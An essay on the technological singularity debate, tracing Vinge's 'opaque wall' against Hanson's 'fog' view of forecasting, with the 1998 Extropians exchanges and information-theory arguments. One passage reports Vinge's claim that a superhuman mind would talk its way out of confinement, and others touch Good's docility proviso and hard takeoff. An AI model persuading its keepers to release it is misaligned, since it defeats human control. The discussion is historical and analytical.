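# Event Horizon or Fog: Whether Prediction Fails Suddenly or Gradually Near Superintelligence

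## What the singularity, the event horizon and the fog stand for

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, the creation of minds greater than human ones and the upheaval that follows. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, began using the name in the 1980s. Writers have argued ever since about how much people living before the singularity can know about the world after it. Vinge described an opaque wall across the future. The economist Robin Hanson replied in 1998 that there is no wall and that our view of the future gets hazier with distance, as it always has. The debate can be hard to follow because its main terms already had meanings in physics and mathematics, and because people have used "the singularity" for at least nine different things.

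### The black hole behind the words

A black hole is a region of space and time from which nothing, including light, can escape. One can form when a very massive star runs out of fuel and collapses under its own weight. The black hole's boundary is the event horizon. Anything that falls through it stays inside, and so do its signals, because they would have to travel faster than light to get out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* places a singularity at the centre. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, density there grows without limit and the equations stop giving answers.

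The singularity and the event horizon limit a forecaster in different ways. At the singularity the theory fails, so no observer could use it to calculate what comes next. At the horizon the laws still hold, so a physicist outside can calculate what will happen to a probe after it falls in, but cannot check the result because no signal will ever come back. In the standard picture, which Scientific American's *Stephen Hawking: "There Are No Black Holes"* describes, an astronaut crosses the event horizon without noticing and dies only later, at the singularity. The physicist Joseph Polchinski and colleagues have since questioned whether the crossing would be so uneventful, but writers on the future borrowed the older picture.

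They also tend to confuse the singularity with the event horizon. Stewart Brand's essay *The Singularity* (1999), written for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that at a singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". A few paragraphs later, Brand describes people who treat whatever lies decades ahead, "beyond the imagined event horizon", as unknowable. He has moved the breakdown from the centre of the black hole, which Hawking was describing, to its edge.

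If the arrival of superhuman minds is like a singularity, then present models of the world stop working there and getting closer will not help. If it is like an event horizon, the world beyond still obeys the laws that hold on this side, outsiders can reason about it, and those who live through the change may never notice a break. An undated blog post, *The event horizon is near*, adds that for someone falling in, the horizon always seems to be further down. Later writers called Vinge's position the "event horizon thesis", which is a slightly odd name for it. The thesis holds that people before the singularity can know nothing, or almost nothing, of what comes after it, and that is closer to what physicists believe about singularities than about horizons.

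Vinge's own account of the name was more modest than either image. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, gave two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing need become infinite there. The curve 1/(T − t) goes to infinity as the time t approaches T, but the curve |t| only has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1 and its value stays finite. In the second analogy, from physics, a singularity is a place where the rules profoundly change, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". "Less knowable" is a matter of degree, so someone who prefers the fog image could accept this description.

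### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through a 1958 memorial article, in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who had died the year before. They had talked about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the passage as the first of three steps towards the modern idea. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, but nothing in the passage shows that Ulam meant the technical term. He wrote about a way of life coming to an end, and mentioned neither intelligent machines nor the limits of prediction.

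The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. His argument concerns speed and control, and does not include the claim that nobody could foresee the results.

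Vinge supplied that claim, first in fiction. In his stories of 1984 to 1986, as Brand retells them, a few people return from isolation outside time to find that civilisation has vanished from the Earth. They piece together the record and see that inventions had been arriving in months, then in days, before the record stops. They call what happened the Singularity. Past it, old trends are no guide, and making sense of events would require models too hard for a human mind. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the essay that made the idea famous, Vinge (1993) named the cause as the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, compared the coming change with the rise of human life on Earth, and expected the technical means to create such entities within thirty years. He had combined von Neumann's break in history with Good's machine, and added that foresight is limited beyond that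 point.

### The Extropians and the discussion of 1998

The people who argued hardest over that limit were the Extropians, technological optimists who gathered around an email list and *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. They were interested in life extension, space settlement, artificial intelligence and uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer. More defined "extropy", a play on entropy, as a measure of such things as intelligence, energy, diversity and growth. In his essay *The Extropian Creed*, Ben Goertzel wrote that the movement was distinctive for combining this optimism with libertarian politics, and that most members wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists the habit of disagreeing with another Extropian on at least one point as one mark of an Extropian.

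Members of the Extropians mailing list disagreed about what "singularity" meant. In a message to the list, *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Hal Finney (1996) reported that some members took it to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, while others saw "more of an event horizon", after which things are so different that earlier people could not comprehend them. Finney remarked that humanity was already in the middle of a singularity by the second definition, since people from a few thousand years ago would find most present activities baffling.

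Another member, Dan Clemmensen, used the word for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997) argued in *Re: Black Goo* that this definition makes the singularity relative to an observer at a particular moment. It would not happen for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded and everything else went as Vinge described. Krieger and colleagues make a related point in their FAQ, that a horizon of this kind would recede as time passes because it "moves with us". Any answer to whether foresight ends suddenly must therefore specify who is predicting and when. For example, prediction from 1998 might have failed abruptly around 2030, even though nobody predicting from 2029 would find a break there.

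In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they seldom examined any one claim for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Hanson's invitees included Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, but none of them commented. Those who did were mostly science fiction authors, such as Gregory Benford and David Brin, and members or friends of the Extropian circle, such as More, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most of them expected superhuman minds sooner or later, so the objections to Vinge's wall came largely from people who shared his premise.

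The fog image comes from Hanson's comment. He saw no sharp horizon that blocks the view of everything beyond it, and wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". "Event fog" is a convenient label for this picture because it contrasts with "event horizon", but the phrase doesn't appear in his comment. The words "as usual" are important because, in his view, the future always looks foggy, and superhuman minds might make it somewhat foggier.

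Hanson did not get the focused debate he wanted. On 16 September Vinge summed up his point to the list in two statements: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson replied the same day that he had been mistaken to think Vinge had in mind a concept specific enough to focus a discussion.

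### Predicting, understanding and controlling

Vinge's second statement is about understanding, while the wall is about prediction, and people easily confuse the two. Of the thirteen commenters, the physicist Michael Nielsen took the most care to define "predictable". His definition requires only grounds for not treating all the possible outcomes as equally likely, not certainty. His example was the American presidential election of 1996. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would, so the election was predictable in the sense that matters for planning.

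Information theory measures the uncertainty of a forecast by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gives each outcome. Two candidates at even odds leave one bit of uncertainty, and odds of 90 to 10 leave about 0.47 bits. For N outcomes, the maximum is log₂ N bits, when all are equally likely. The event horizon thesis claims that a forecaster's uncertainty jumps to the maximum, or close to it, at the singularity. On the fog view, it rises towards the maximum without a jump. A confident forecaster can still be wrong, so forecasts have to be checked against the results to see whether they beat guessing. The span over which a forecaster still beats guessing is their forecast reach, and the date at which it runs out is their prediction horizon.

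Nielsen's standard has two weaknesses. First, whether outcomes are "equally likely" depends on how one lists them. If the list is "people survive" and "people do not", survival has a one in two chance. If survival is split into ten varieties and all eleven outcomes are treated as equally likely, its chance becomes ten in eleven. Second, very little knowledge is enough to make the future count as predictable. A forecaster who can show that no future mind will send signals faster than light has already ruled something out, so the future is to that extent predictable. This refutes the claim that nothing can be known, but it would be little help to someone who wants to know whether there will still be jobs or governments.

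Understanding something is different from being able to predict it. Seismologists can explain an earthquake well after it happens but cannot predict the day of the next one. Nielsen likewise warned that understanding does not necessarily imply predictability. Prediction is also possible without understanding, as when Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from the regular intervals in their records with no correct idea of what an eclipse was. So even if no person could follow the thoughts of superhuman minds, Vinge would need a further argument to show that nobody could forecast what those minds will do.

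Good's proviso that the machine be docile is a condition on control, and it could fail even in a future that everybody saw coming, as when a town watches a flood rise. Vinge tied control mainly to speed. In the 2005 talk he distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the passage through the singularity takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, arrive without obvious precursors and lie "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". Control requires some prediction, because people who cannot tell what their actions will lead to have no basis for choosing among them. Prediction can also depend on control, as when a builder can say what a house will look like next spring because the builder is the one putting it up.

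### Claims that share a name

In a 1998 comment, published in a collection by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2000), Bostrom distinguished at least three things that people call the singularity. Verticality is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is a point "beyond which we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to expect all three, but found it unclear whether all three were part of the definition. If only the first two came true, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, worth settling only so that people would not talk past one another.

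The three need not occur together. Bostrom imagined a world without superintelligence but with mature nanotechnology, machines that can build almost anything from individual molecules. Progress there would be very fast by the standards of the 1990s, but he expected no singularity, because complicated machines would still be hard to design and nanotechnology would take several years to make most things. Max More expected superintelligence to bring a surge but not Verticality, because slow institutions and economies would hold it back. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, thought that Unpredictability had already arrived without the other two, since nobody had a relevant model of how civilisation was developing and most people had never tried to form one, and he wrote that for them the singularity point was in the past.

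Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist on the same list, divided the word "singularity" differently, into three meanings that Damien Broderick reports in his comment in the collection. In the Transcension, people change themselves by augmentation or uploading into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on, because it gets too weird. Broderick noted that the Wall looks rather like the Transcension, but only as a side effect of ignorance. The Wall is a limit on what observers can know, whereas the Transcension is a change in the world. Sandberg's Wall is also softer than Bostrom's Unpredictability, since people could still predict or understand a little beyond it,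 and it covers understanding as well as prediction.

Unlike the other meanings, the Inflexion Point describes a singularity that does not threaten foresight at all. Krieger and colleagues give it as the Extropians' own definition: progress must slow as it nears physical limits, so at some point it is at its fastest, and that moment is singular in the sense that it happens once. Sandberg's later survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), gives the simplest such curve as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the stock of knowledge, K is the maximum possible knowledge, and r is a constant that sets the pace. The curve is close to exponential while X is small. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, then slows. A forecaster who trusted this curve would expect the decades after the singularity to be easier to foresee than the decades just before it, because less would be changing.

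By then the list of meanings had grown to nine, and Sandberg remarked that even Vinge's essay used several of them. He saw three main groupings, which he traced back to Bostrom's comment: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same division in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), where he named the prediction-horizon school the Event Horizon. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* (2012), a reference entry on a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, credits the view to Vinge. The confusion has since led some people to stop using the word "singularity". AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, notes that writers have used it inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, now rarely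 use it. Of Sandberg's nine meanings, only the prediction horizon is a claim about what people can know, while the other eight describe something that might happen to technology or society.

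## The case that prediction stops at a boundary

### Where Vinge drew the line

Vinge first used "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman minds in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. He published the idea in a short opinion piece in *Omni* in January 1983. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the main passage. Vinge expected people to create intelligences greater than their own before long, and he called what would follow a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was comparing the singularity to the centre of the black hole, not to its event horizon.

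He concluded that novelists could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead would need to include a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

The longer statement is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay Vinge presented to a NASA symposium that March. It mentions neither black holes nor an event horizon, and neither does the slightly changed version for the magazine Whole Earth Review, which Vinge put online as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). People often assume that the black hole comparison comes from this essay. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, for example, reprints a press summary that goes straight from the 1993 essay to Vinge comparing the future with "the singularity at the edge of a black hole".

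The one image from physics in the NASA text is a shock in a compressible flow, which moves closer "as we accelerate through the critical speed". A shock is the thin layer near a fast aircraft where pressure and density change abruptly. Vinge used it only to suggest that the singularity comes nearer as progress speeds up, and he dropped the sentence from the magazine version. The image fits poorly with the claim that prediction stops at a boundary. The equations for smooth flow break down at a shock, but mass, momentum and energy are conserved across it, so engineers can calculate the conditions on the far side from those on the near side.

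Other people applied the event horizon metaphor to Vinge's position, and he accepted it. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Orban raised the "event horizon interpretation" of the singularity. Vinge answered that he probably leaned more than most people toward the event horizon and the view that we can't see beyond it.

### How the argument runs

The argument in Vinge's 1993 essay, which he did not set out in numbered steps, starts from what drives change. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can model the world in their heads and imagine the results of different actions, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Human minds produce nearly everything that social and economic forecasters study. A forecaster who extends a trend in trade, population or computer speed therefore assumes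 that people will keep producing it in roughly the same way.

The next step in the argument is that a greater mind would be a new kind of cause. In a 2001 interview with Locus, Vinge said the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. He contrasted this with von Neumann's idea, in which technological progress by itself becomes too advanced to follow. Vinge's version puts the boundary at a particular time, when something smarter than people first takes over the work of invention. Progress alone can speed up for centuries without any one year being special.

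The argument applies only to superhuman minds that differ from ours in kind. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. If the new minds were only faster, a forecaster could keep today's models of human behaviour and assume that events happen sooner. Those models become useless only if the new minds differ from ours in the ways that the models describe.

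From there Vinge concluded that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected all the previous rules to stop applying, perhaps in an instant.

How literally Vinge meant this varied. In 1995 he told Kevin Kelly of Wired that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In his 1998 replies to Hanson's commenters, he wrote that his intuition still supported the strong version of the claim but that he had no "killer argument" for it. He thought a milder version very credible, in which progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that what things are like afterwards is "probably" unknown from our perspective.

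The 1993 essay fits the milder form better, because Vinge discarded the old models and then described the world beyond them. Its networks would have extremely high bandwidth, and minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, so ideas of good and evil suited to separate, unchanging individuals would no longer apply. He also argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up, because one that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. These forecasts may be wrong, but Vinge relied on some model of superhuman minds to make them.

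### What the novelists ran into

Vinge's evidence that careful forecasting hits a wall came from his own trade. "Hard" science fiction writers try to work out in detail what technology will do for people, and they could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. According to Vinge, more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future" over the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. Their most diligent extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Even a civilisation spread over a few planets now seemed to lie beyond the wall, because superhuman minds would probably arrive before people had settled the planets.

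Vinge's story *Bookworm, Run!* (1966) is about a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence. He met the difficulty early, when he proposed a sequel in which a human got the same treatment. The editor John Campbell turned it down, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people return to an empty Earth from "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still. The SF Encyclopedia notes that this device lets the novel skip the time in which the singularity is supposed to have happened. The characters have rival theories about what happened to everybody, and Vinge never shows the event itself. He could write about the same people just before and long after it because none of them had lived through it.

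His Zones of Thought novels, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), put the boundary in space instead. In these books, the limits on thought and travel depend on distance from the centre of the galaxy. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing goes faster than light and no machine becomes superhuman. Further out is the Beyond, where ships travel faster than light and machines are cleverer. Superhuman minds, which the characters call Powers, can live only in the outermost region, the Transcend. Human beings can therefore still have adventures thousands of years from now without a singularity having wiped them out. In 1998 Vinge described the Zones as a playing field where he could try out different possibilities. In the Slow Zone stories, technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

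All this is good evidence that superhuman characters are hard to write, but weaker evidence about forecasting. A novelist has to invent particular people and events and make them convincing, whereas a forecaster may need only the odds on a few broad outcomes. Damien Sullivan, another member of the Extropians list, argued in July 1998 that Vinge was troubled by being unable to imagine the possibilities at all, not by being unable to predict how things will turn out, since science fiction writers expect to be wrong about the future. Vinge's own fiction suggests that this inability is not total. The villain of *A Fire Upon the Deep* is a superhuman mind, and the human characters can tell that it means to go on conquering.

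Later writers found other ways round the wall. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), superhuman machines rebuild the solar system while characters who are still recognisably human watch from outside. Nobody can say whether such a story is accurate, but Stross was evidently able to imagine one.

Vinge also expected signs of the boundary to appear before anyone reached it. In 1993 he wrote that radical ideas that used to take decades to become commonplace now seemed to need about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Comic book writers were wondering how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. On this account, people can see less and less far ahead for years before the singularity, and prediction stops only when it arrives, so a gradual shortening beforehand is not evidence against the boundary. The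 two sides disagree over what people can still predict when the singularity arrives.

### No odds on anything physics allows

Some of Vinge's readers went further than he did. In July 1998, two months before Hanson's organised discussion, Dan Clemmensen described the position of the "radical singulatarian community", by which he jokingly meant himself and perhaps his fellow list member Eugene Leitl. Clemmensen thought it impossible to assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. He was therefore keenly interested in forecasts up to the arrival of a superintelligence, but had little interest in anything after it.

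Hanson objected that the claim was false as stated, and Clemmensen agreed, since he could assign any number between 0 and 1. He meant that he could think of "no reasonable way to defend any particular choice". To show why, he listed seven motives that a superintelligence might have, each with an action that might follow. One that wanted to become more intelligent quickly might turn the mass of the solar system into a computer. One that thought humanity wonderful as it is might go into hiding and suppress all research that could lead to a rival. One that wanted to die might end itself, and one that decided superintelligences were bad might end itself and humanity too. He then asked how anyone could assign probabilities to the motives, or to each action given its motive.

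The standard way to combine the two is P(a) = Σ P(m) × P(a|m). The probability of an action a is the sum, over every possible motive m, of the probability of that motive times the probability that it leads to the action. This is a weighted average, so it must lie between the smallest and largest values of P(a|m). If Clemmensen is right that nobody can say anything about P(m), the average could fall anywhere in that range, and a single strange motive can make the range very wide. Even if many motives would lead a superintelligence to preserve itself, a desire to die would bring the lower limit on the probability of self-preservation close to zero. His claim therefore depends on there being no grounds at all for thinking some motives less likely than others.

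Hanson suggested two grounds for prediction, selection among competing minds and the motives they inherit from their makers. Clemmensen replied that selection needs a population that replicates and mutates, while the only superintelligence that matters to us is the one our own singularity produces. He added that a superintelligence would control its own motives, so it might keep the inherited ones, but this was "by no means certain, or even likely". He then joked that his own rules did not let him assign this a probability either way. But it is hard to argue for long about what lies past the boundary without judging what is likely. Clemmensen had also done so when he wrote that the most likely beginning was explosive growth in which the new mind added computers but no more people.

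In another message Clemmensen described what remains to us as a "uniform probability distribution" over the futures that physics allows. This is different from having no defensible probability for an event, because a uniform distribution assigns a probability to every event. It also requires a complete list of possibilities, which he had said nobody could write. It shares a weakness with Nielsen's definition of "predictable", since the probabilities depend on how one lists the outcomes. The superintelligence destroys itself in two of the seven entries on Clemmensen's own list, and anybody could change that share by thinking of more motives.

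Clemmensen's best argument was about expertise. Hanson had remarked that somebody who cannot calculate the temperature of a black hole should not conclude that nobody can. Clemmensen answered that he could look the temperature up or ask an expert, then check the answer from first principles, but that the psychology of superintelligences had no literature and no experts. He added that even books about human motivation were unreliable. This was a fair description of 1998, but it doesn't show that the subject can't be studied, because every science once lacked experts and a literature.

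### Leitl's doubts about the questions

Leitl shared Clemmensen's conclusion. He thought anyone forecasting a world after the singularity could safely rule out only what breaks physical law, and that we know too little for this to be a strict limit. In a message that Hanson quoted, he said he was not even sure that Darwinian evolution would still apply.

Leitl also objected that the questions themselves may stop making sense. Hanson had asked what he and an ancestor living in 1898 would each expect of their descendants in 2098: how many there would be, how much they would weigh, how long they would live, how many children they would have, how far away they would settle and what religion they would follow. Leitl doubted that "number", "human" and "individual" would still mean something by then, and asked what death was. He admitted that he was being "deliberately nonconstructively dadaist"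 and that he favoured more conservative scenarios.

The teasing has a serious point. If people can copy and merge themselves, as Vinge imagined, the average age at death has no clear value. Widening the forecast range, the usual response to uncertainty, does not help because no number would be correct. But a forecaster can still estimate how likely a concept is to stop applying, and Leitl's list is a set of such guesses. His doubt about Darwin is also conditional. Natural selection works wherever things make imperfect copies of themselves and some copies do better than others. It would fail in a world with a single mind that never copies itself, as Clemmensen argued, but not in a world with a million competing minds.

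Leitl considered long-range forecasts dangerous as well as unreliable, because over decades of dramatic growth they give people the illusion that they can plan their future sensibly. He preferred to accept a "shrinking window of predictability" and build that into his plans. He also thought that someone who passed through the singularity would notice only that life got more hectic, and that the result would be incomprehensible only to people who had stayed behind. Vinge recalled in the interview with Orban that the roboticist Hans Moravec had told him much the same in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find it smooth. Vinge accepted that his claims might turn out to be moot if people became smarter on the way, which would make the boundary a limit only for those who keep their present minds.

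### Yudkowsky's two accounts

In his 1998 comment for Hanson's discussion, Yudkowsky gave a more general reason than a lack of experts. He argued that people who imagine life after the singularity change one thing about the present world and fill in the rest with default assumptions, based on what they have seen to be normal. He traced what is normal back to evolution, the physics of everyday objects and the game theory of mortal beings, and claimed that "none of these principles survive".

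He argued that a superintelligence could override anything evolution had produced, because it could design better. He also argued that everyday physics is wasteful, since a basketball in flight uses an astronomical number of particles to do what amounts to a simple calculation. A superintelligence could simulate the ball and use the particles for something else. On game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent. He therefore proposed that anyone who wants to argue about life after the singularity must be able to program the argument into an AI that starts with no assumptions. When people asked what that life would be like, he answered "Mu", a word from Zen Buddhism that rejects the question.

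The test is good and would get rid of many bad forecasts, such as those that give a superintelligence human jealousy or a human fear of boredom. But it does not rule out all arguments, as Yudkowsky's own show. Although he had ruled out ordinary expectations about the future, his claims about evolution and physics are predictions of what a superintelligence would do, on the grounds that it designs well and dislikes waste. He offered only questions about game theory, leaving open that it survives. He also predicted that if the singularity was evil, the beings that emerged from it would recognise this and mend their ways or shut down.

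By 2007 Yudkowsky placed himself in the Intelligence Explosion school and was describing the Event Horizon position from outside. His essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names Vinge as the Event Horizon school's advocate and gives each school a core claim and a strong claim. The Event Horizon school's core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, that technology will soon improve on them, and that the resulting future will be far weirder than most science fiction and different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is "absolutely unpredictable", because only a mind at least as smart as the new ones could know what they would do.

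He observed that the core claims of the three schools support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. People who extend Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, to 2099 assume that the arrival of minds smarter than ours will not disturb the trend. This assumption contradicts both the strong claim of the Event Horizon school and the idea that such minds would speed up progress.

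The core claim is better supported than the strong one, and it matters even to a forecaster who rejects the strong one. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that superhuman minds will arrive before 2099, a forecast for that year that simply extends human trends covers only half of the possibilities. The other half needs separate reasoning, but the core claim gives no reason to think that such reasoning must fail.

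### From "our models fail" to "no model can work"

That missing reason is the weak point in every version of the argument. A model that treats human minds as the cause of progress will break down when something else becomes the cause, but some present models never relied on human minds and so need not break down. Clemmensen and Leitl both made an exception for physics, which must also cover whatever physics implies, such as limits on speed and energy.

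The failure of existing models doesn't mean that nobody could build a new one in time. When physicists found that Newton's mechanics fails for very fast objects, they replaced it with relativity and kept Newton for slow ones. Vinge's own explanation of the metaphor, in his 1998 replies, allows for the same outcome. He described a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. Defenders of a sharp boundary can fairly answer that physicists could run experiments on fast objects, whereas nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists. That makes a better model harder to find and trust, but not impossible.

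Information theory gives a way to state the strict event horizon thesis. Let X be something to forecast about the world after the singularity, and let E be all the evidence available before it. The mutual information, I(X;E) = H(X) − H(X|E), is the uncertainty about X without the evidence minus the average uncertainty with it. If two outcomes start at even odds and the evidence always moves them to 90 to 10 one way or the other, I(X;E) is about 0.53 bits. The strict thesis holds that I(X;E) is zero for every X that physics leaves open, which requires X to be statistically independent of everything people could know beforehand.

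It would be surprising if the first superintelligence's later behaviour were independent of everything on our side of the boundary, because somebody will build or grow it from particular materials and for particular purposes. Something would have to erase the influence of those origins. That might happen if every starting point leads to the same end, but then there is only one end to predict, and somebody might be able to predict it by reasoning about superintelligences in general.

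The more promising defence is that the influence persists but nobody can trace it. The weather a month from now depends on the air today, yet forecasters cannot measure today's air finely enough to say whether it will rain on a given afternoon. Vinge made a similar point in the 1993 essay, writing that people set the initial conditions, but that even the largest avalanche starts from something small, and it may not be clear what the right nudge is. If the singularity is like that, even a large amount of evidence gathered beforehand could be nearly useless for predicting details.

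Even so, a forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next January can say that January will be colder than July. To show that prediction stops at a boundary rather than only losing detail, a defender of the strict thesis would have to show that the singularity leaves no such regularities, or none that people could discover beforehand. Neither Vinge nor the Extropians showed this. Yudkowsky's strong claim, that only a mind's equal can predict it, would be enough if it were true of broad outcomes as well as single moves.

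## The case that foresight fades by degrees

Hanson thought that people already knew something about the world after the singularity, that they could learn more, and that their knowledge would not drop away at any particular date. He argued for this in July 1998, when he answered Clemmensen and Leitl on the Extropians list, and again that September, in his comment on Vinge. He did not claim that the world after the singularity would be easy to foresee.

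### Better forecasts can be less certain

Early in the July exchange, Hanson asked Leitl whether forecasts he might make in 1998 about 2098 would be any more accurate, on average, than those an ancestor of his might have made in 1898. Someone who expects a singularity before 2098, and thinks nobody can know anything about the world after it, ought to answer no, which would mean that a century of science had taught people nothing about 2098.

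Leitl held that a forecaster could safely rule out only what physics forbids. Hanson answered, in a passage Leitl quoted in his reply, that a forecaster does not have to rule anything out. One forecast is better than another if it gives a higher probability to what actually happens, and spreading the odds more widely sometimes achieves that.

Suppose the ancestor in 1898 gave a 99 percent chance that his typical descendant in 2098 would die before the age of 120. A forecaster in 1998 who had read about life extension might give that only a 70 percent chance. The later forecast is much less certain, with an entropy of 0.88 bits against 0.08. One common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the later probabilities are right, the later forecaster's expected advantage is Σ p log₂(p/q), or about 1.1 bits, where p stands for the later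 probabilities and q for the earlier ones. This advantage can never be negative, and it is zero only when the two forecasters agree. So forecasts can become less certain while foresight improves, because one of the things people learned in the twentieth century was how much might happen.

The calculation assumes that the later odds are right, as Hanson did when he added "assuming I'm rational". Leitl accepted the point but thought it useless: "Yes you would, much good this will do you." Whether it is useful depends on the decision. Someone planning the details of a great-grandchild's life would gain nothing from the wider odds, but an insurer that had promised to pay pensions for life would care a great deal whether the chance of very long lives was 1 percent or 30 percent.

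### Why Hanson saw no cliff

Clemmensen and Leitl had asked Hanson how anybody could derive such numbers. On 20 July Hanson complained that they seemed to first reject the whole inquiry and then demand textbooks full of formulas. He offered some formulas from his own paper, which derived from first principles how our descendants would spread through space.

Clemmensen called the paper well reasoned but objected to its assumptions that a superintelligence wants to expand and that there is more than one of them. A superintelligence might examine itself and conclude that all such minds would rather merge. Hanson replied that he assumed only that some parts of our descendants expand, and that their strategies vary. If one lineage in a thousand keeps settling new places and doubling its numbers while the rest stay as they are, it will about equal all the others combined after ten doublings and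 outnumber them about a thousand to one after twenty. A forecaster can then say what most minds will be like without knowing what the typical mind wanted at the start.

This argument would not apply to Clemmensen's lone superintelligence if nothing in it replicated. Hanson found such an entity hard to picture, and asked whether it would divide itself into modules to cope with complexity. If it did, some modules might spread at the expense of others, and selection would continue inside it. But a single mind might suppress such modules, much as a healthy body destroys most of the cells that start to multiply on their own.

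Clemmensen argued that a superintelligence would control its own motives. Hanson answered that cultures have had a lot of control over theirs for thousands of years, since they decide what to teach their young, yet selection has still had a big effect on which cultures exist today. In another message, he wrote that he expected greater intelligence to change motives rather little. Cleverer creatures might foresee what selection favours and get there sooner, or try to bring their conflicting inherited wishes under simpler principles, but he saw no other reason to expect much change. Selection and inheritance give little support to a wish to die, one of the motives on Clemmensen's list.

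This gives forecasters a reason to think some motives less likely than others, which Clemmensen had said nobody could have. The reason is stronger for the long run, because selection acts on many minds over many generations. It helps little in predicting what the first superintelligence will do in its first week, which could matter more to humans than anything later.

Hanson also wrote that only a tiny fraction of what people know takes the form of equations derived from first principles, so a lack of equations doesn't mean that people know nothing. Even if they did know nothing, he added, they might still learn something by trying. Clemmensen thought lowering the standard for knowledge was dangerous, because confidence without derivations had produced Christianity, communism and Freudian psychology. Leitl raised the more troublesome objection that most past predictions now look ludicrous,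 and that although a few were more or less accurate, people at the time could not tell which ones. A good forecast is of little use to someone who cannot tell it from the bad ones. Forecasters can earn trust by doing well on short-range questions, but this helps only if their skill carries over to long-range ones.

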